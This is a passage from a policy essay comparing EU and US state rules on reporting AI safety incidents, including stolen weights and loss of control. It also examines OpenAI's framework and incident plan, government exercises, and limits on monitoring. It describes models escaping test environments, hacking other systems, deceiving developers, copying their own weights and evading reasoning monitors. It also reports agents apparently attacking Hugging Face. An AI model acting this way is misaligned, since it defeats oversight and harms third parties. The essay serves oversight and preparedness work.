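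| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Developers report serious harm | Developers report serious security breaches, including stolen weights | A named risk that developers must assess; they report a model that copies out its own weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reportable if it causes catastrophic harm | Reportable if the theft leads to death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury; some deception of the developer also counts | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
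| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases |

California's law and the EU code differ most on stolen weights. Under California's definition, a theft becomes a "critical safety incident" only when it results in death or bodily injury. The weights of a developer's most dangerous model could be stolen, and the developer would have no duty under that part of the law to tell the state until someone was hurt, when it would be too late to recover the copy. The EU code's five-day deadline does not depend on injury, so it gives the authorities a chance to prepare.

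California's definition of loss of control has a similar gap. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the definition covers the event only if the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived its developer to get around controls. Catastrophic damage generally means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in losses. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably doubt whether a given breakout qualifies, and a regulator would learn most from the doubtful cases.

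California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A shorter deadline would not have sped up that discovery.

The state laws also have a design basis, because they apply mainly to the largest companies and models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the Illinois thresholds as annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller developer's model, or one that becomes dangerous through methods that need less computing, can fall outside the main duties no matter how much harm it could do.

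Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to require such audits. Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries matter because a model can cause harm before its release.

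The state laws require a large developer to publish how it will identify and respond to a critical safety incident. None of them specifies what the developer must be able to do, such as stop every copy of a model within ten minutes, so they contain no equivalent of the portable pump. A requirement that specific could quickly become outdated, but a vague one leaves the developer to decide how much preparation is enough.

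### How one developer turns the duties into procedures

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), is the company's public account of how it meets SB 53 and the EU code. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for OpenAI's compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks, is responsible for it in the EU. Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates the risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control. Its approach to assessing a fourth area, harmful manipulation, is still at an early stage. The company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This resembles writing down what would show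 an assumption to be false, and something similar would have helped TEPCO.

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. An alert can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how serious the incident is, notify the right teams, contain the harm and look for the root cause. They also check which laws require a report and send it by the deadline. The steps are the same whatever the cause, so this is the kind of general plan the NRC wanted from power plants.

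However, the published summary does not include target times, name who can order a shutdown, or commit the company to rehearsing one. A company has good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but it could publish how often it holds drills and how long they take without helping anyone break in.

Detection is the larger difficulty, because the response plan relies partly on automated monitoring to raise the alarm. OpenAI sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its step-by-step reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. The alarm is therefore most likely to fail in the most serious incidents, like a flood alarm at a nuclear plant installed where a flood would disable it. A plan for Tier 3 would need triggers that do not depend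 on detecting evasion, such as a fixed limit on how long the model runs before people shut it down and inspect its work. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so it may still add such a trigger.

### Government plans and exercises

Governments have planned more for attacks on AI systems than for systems that people can no longer control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024, in which participants talked through an imagined security incident. In January 2025, it published a playbook based partly on those exercises. The playbook mostly covers what companies should voluntarily tell the agency and how the agency shares it, which suggests that the exercises exposed problems with sharing information. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the government's existing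 playbooks for cyber incidents.

A RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), divides the response to such an incident into detecting it, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. These steps are recommendations, and a government would still have to decide who carries them out.

Sharing information is necessary, but it does not show whether anyone can stop a model. To test this, a government and a developer could run timed walkthroughs like those used at nuclear plants. Each walkthrough would start from a loss of function, such as "the usual shutdown command does nothing", without giving a cause. Participants would record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to cut the power, how many data centres that person has to call, and what else stops working when the power goes off. The failure of OpenAI's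 automatic stop in September 2026 is a good reason to do this before an emergency.

### Whether preparation excuses weak prevention

Some people worry that a good emergency plan will make companies and regulators less careful about preventing the emergency, and there is some evidence for this. The NRC dropped a proposed requirement that plants be able to track radioactive releases from several reactors at once, partly because the other emergency measures had made such releases less likely. Little may have been lost, since the plants had already installed the equipment and promised to keep it.

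OpenAI makes a similar tradeoff for harmful manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than testing the model beforehand. It may be right about influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model. But monitoring begins after the public has access, so some people may be manipulated before anyone responds.

The best reply to this objection is Fukushima, where confidence in prevention had made preparation seem unnecessary, rather than the other way round. Miller and colleagues therefore asked plants to re-evaluate their flood and earthquake protection, upgrade it where necessary, and also prepare for a long blackout.

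A regulator can assess a developer's safeguards and its emergency plan separately, so that strength in one doesn't excuse weakness in the other. The regulator gives no credit for the plan when judging the safeguards, and assumes the safeguards have failed when judging the plan. This is more work for the developer, which has to pass both tests. Separate assessment matters most for stolen weights, which no emergency plan can recover.
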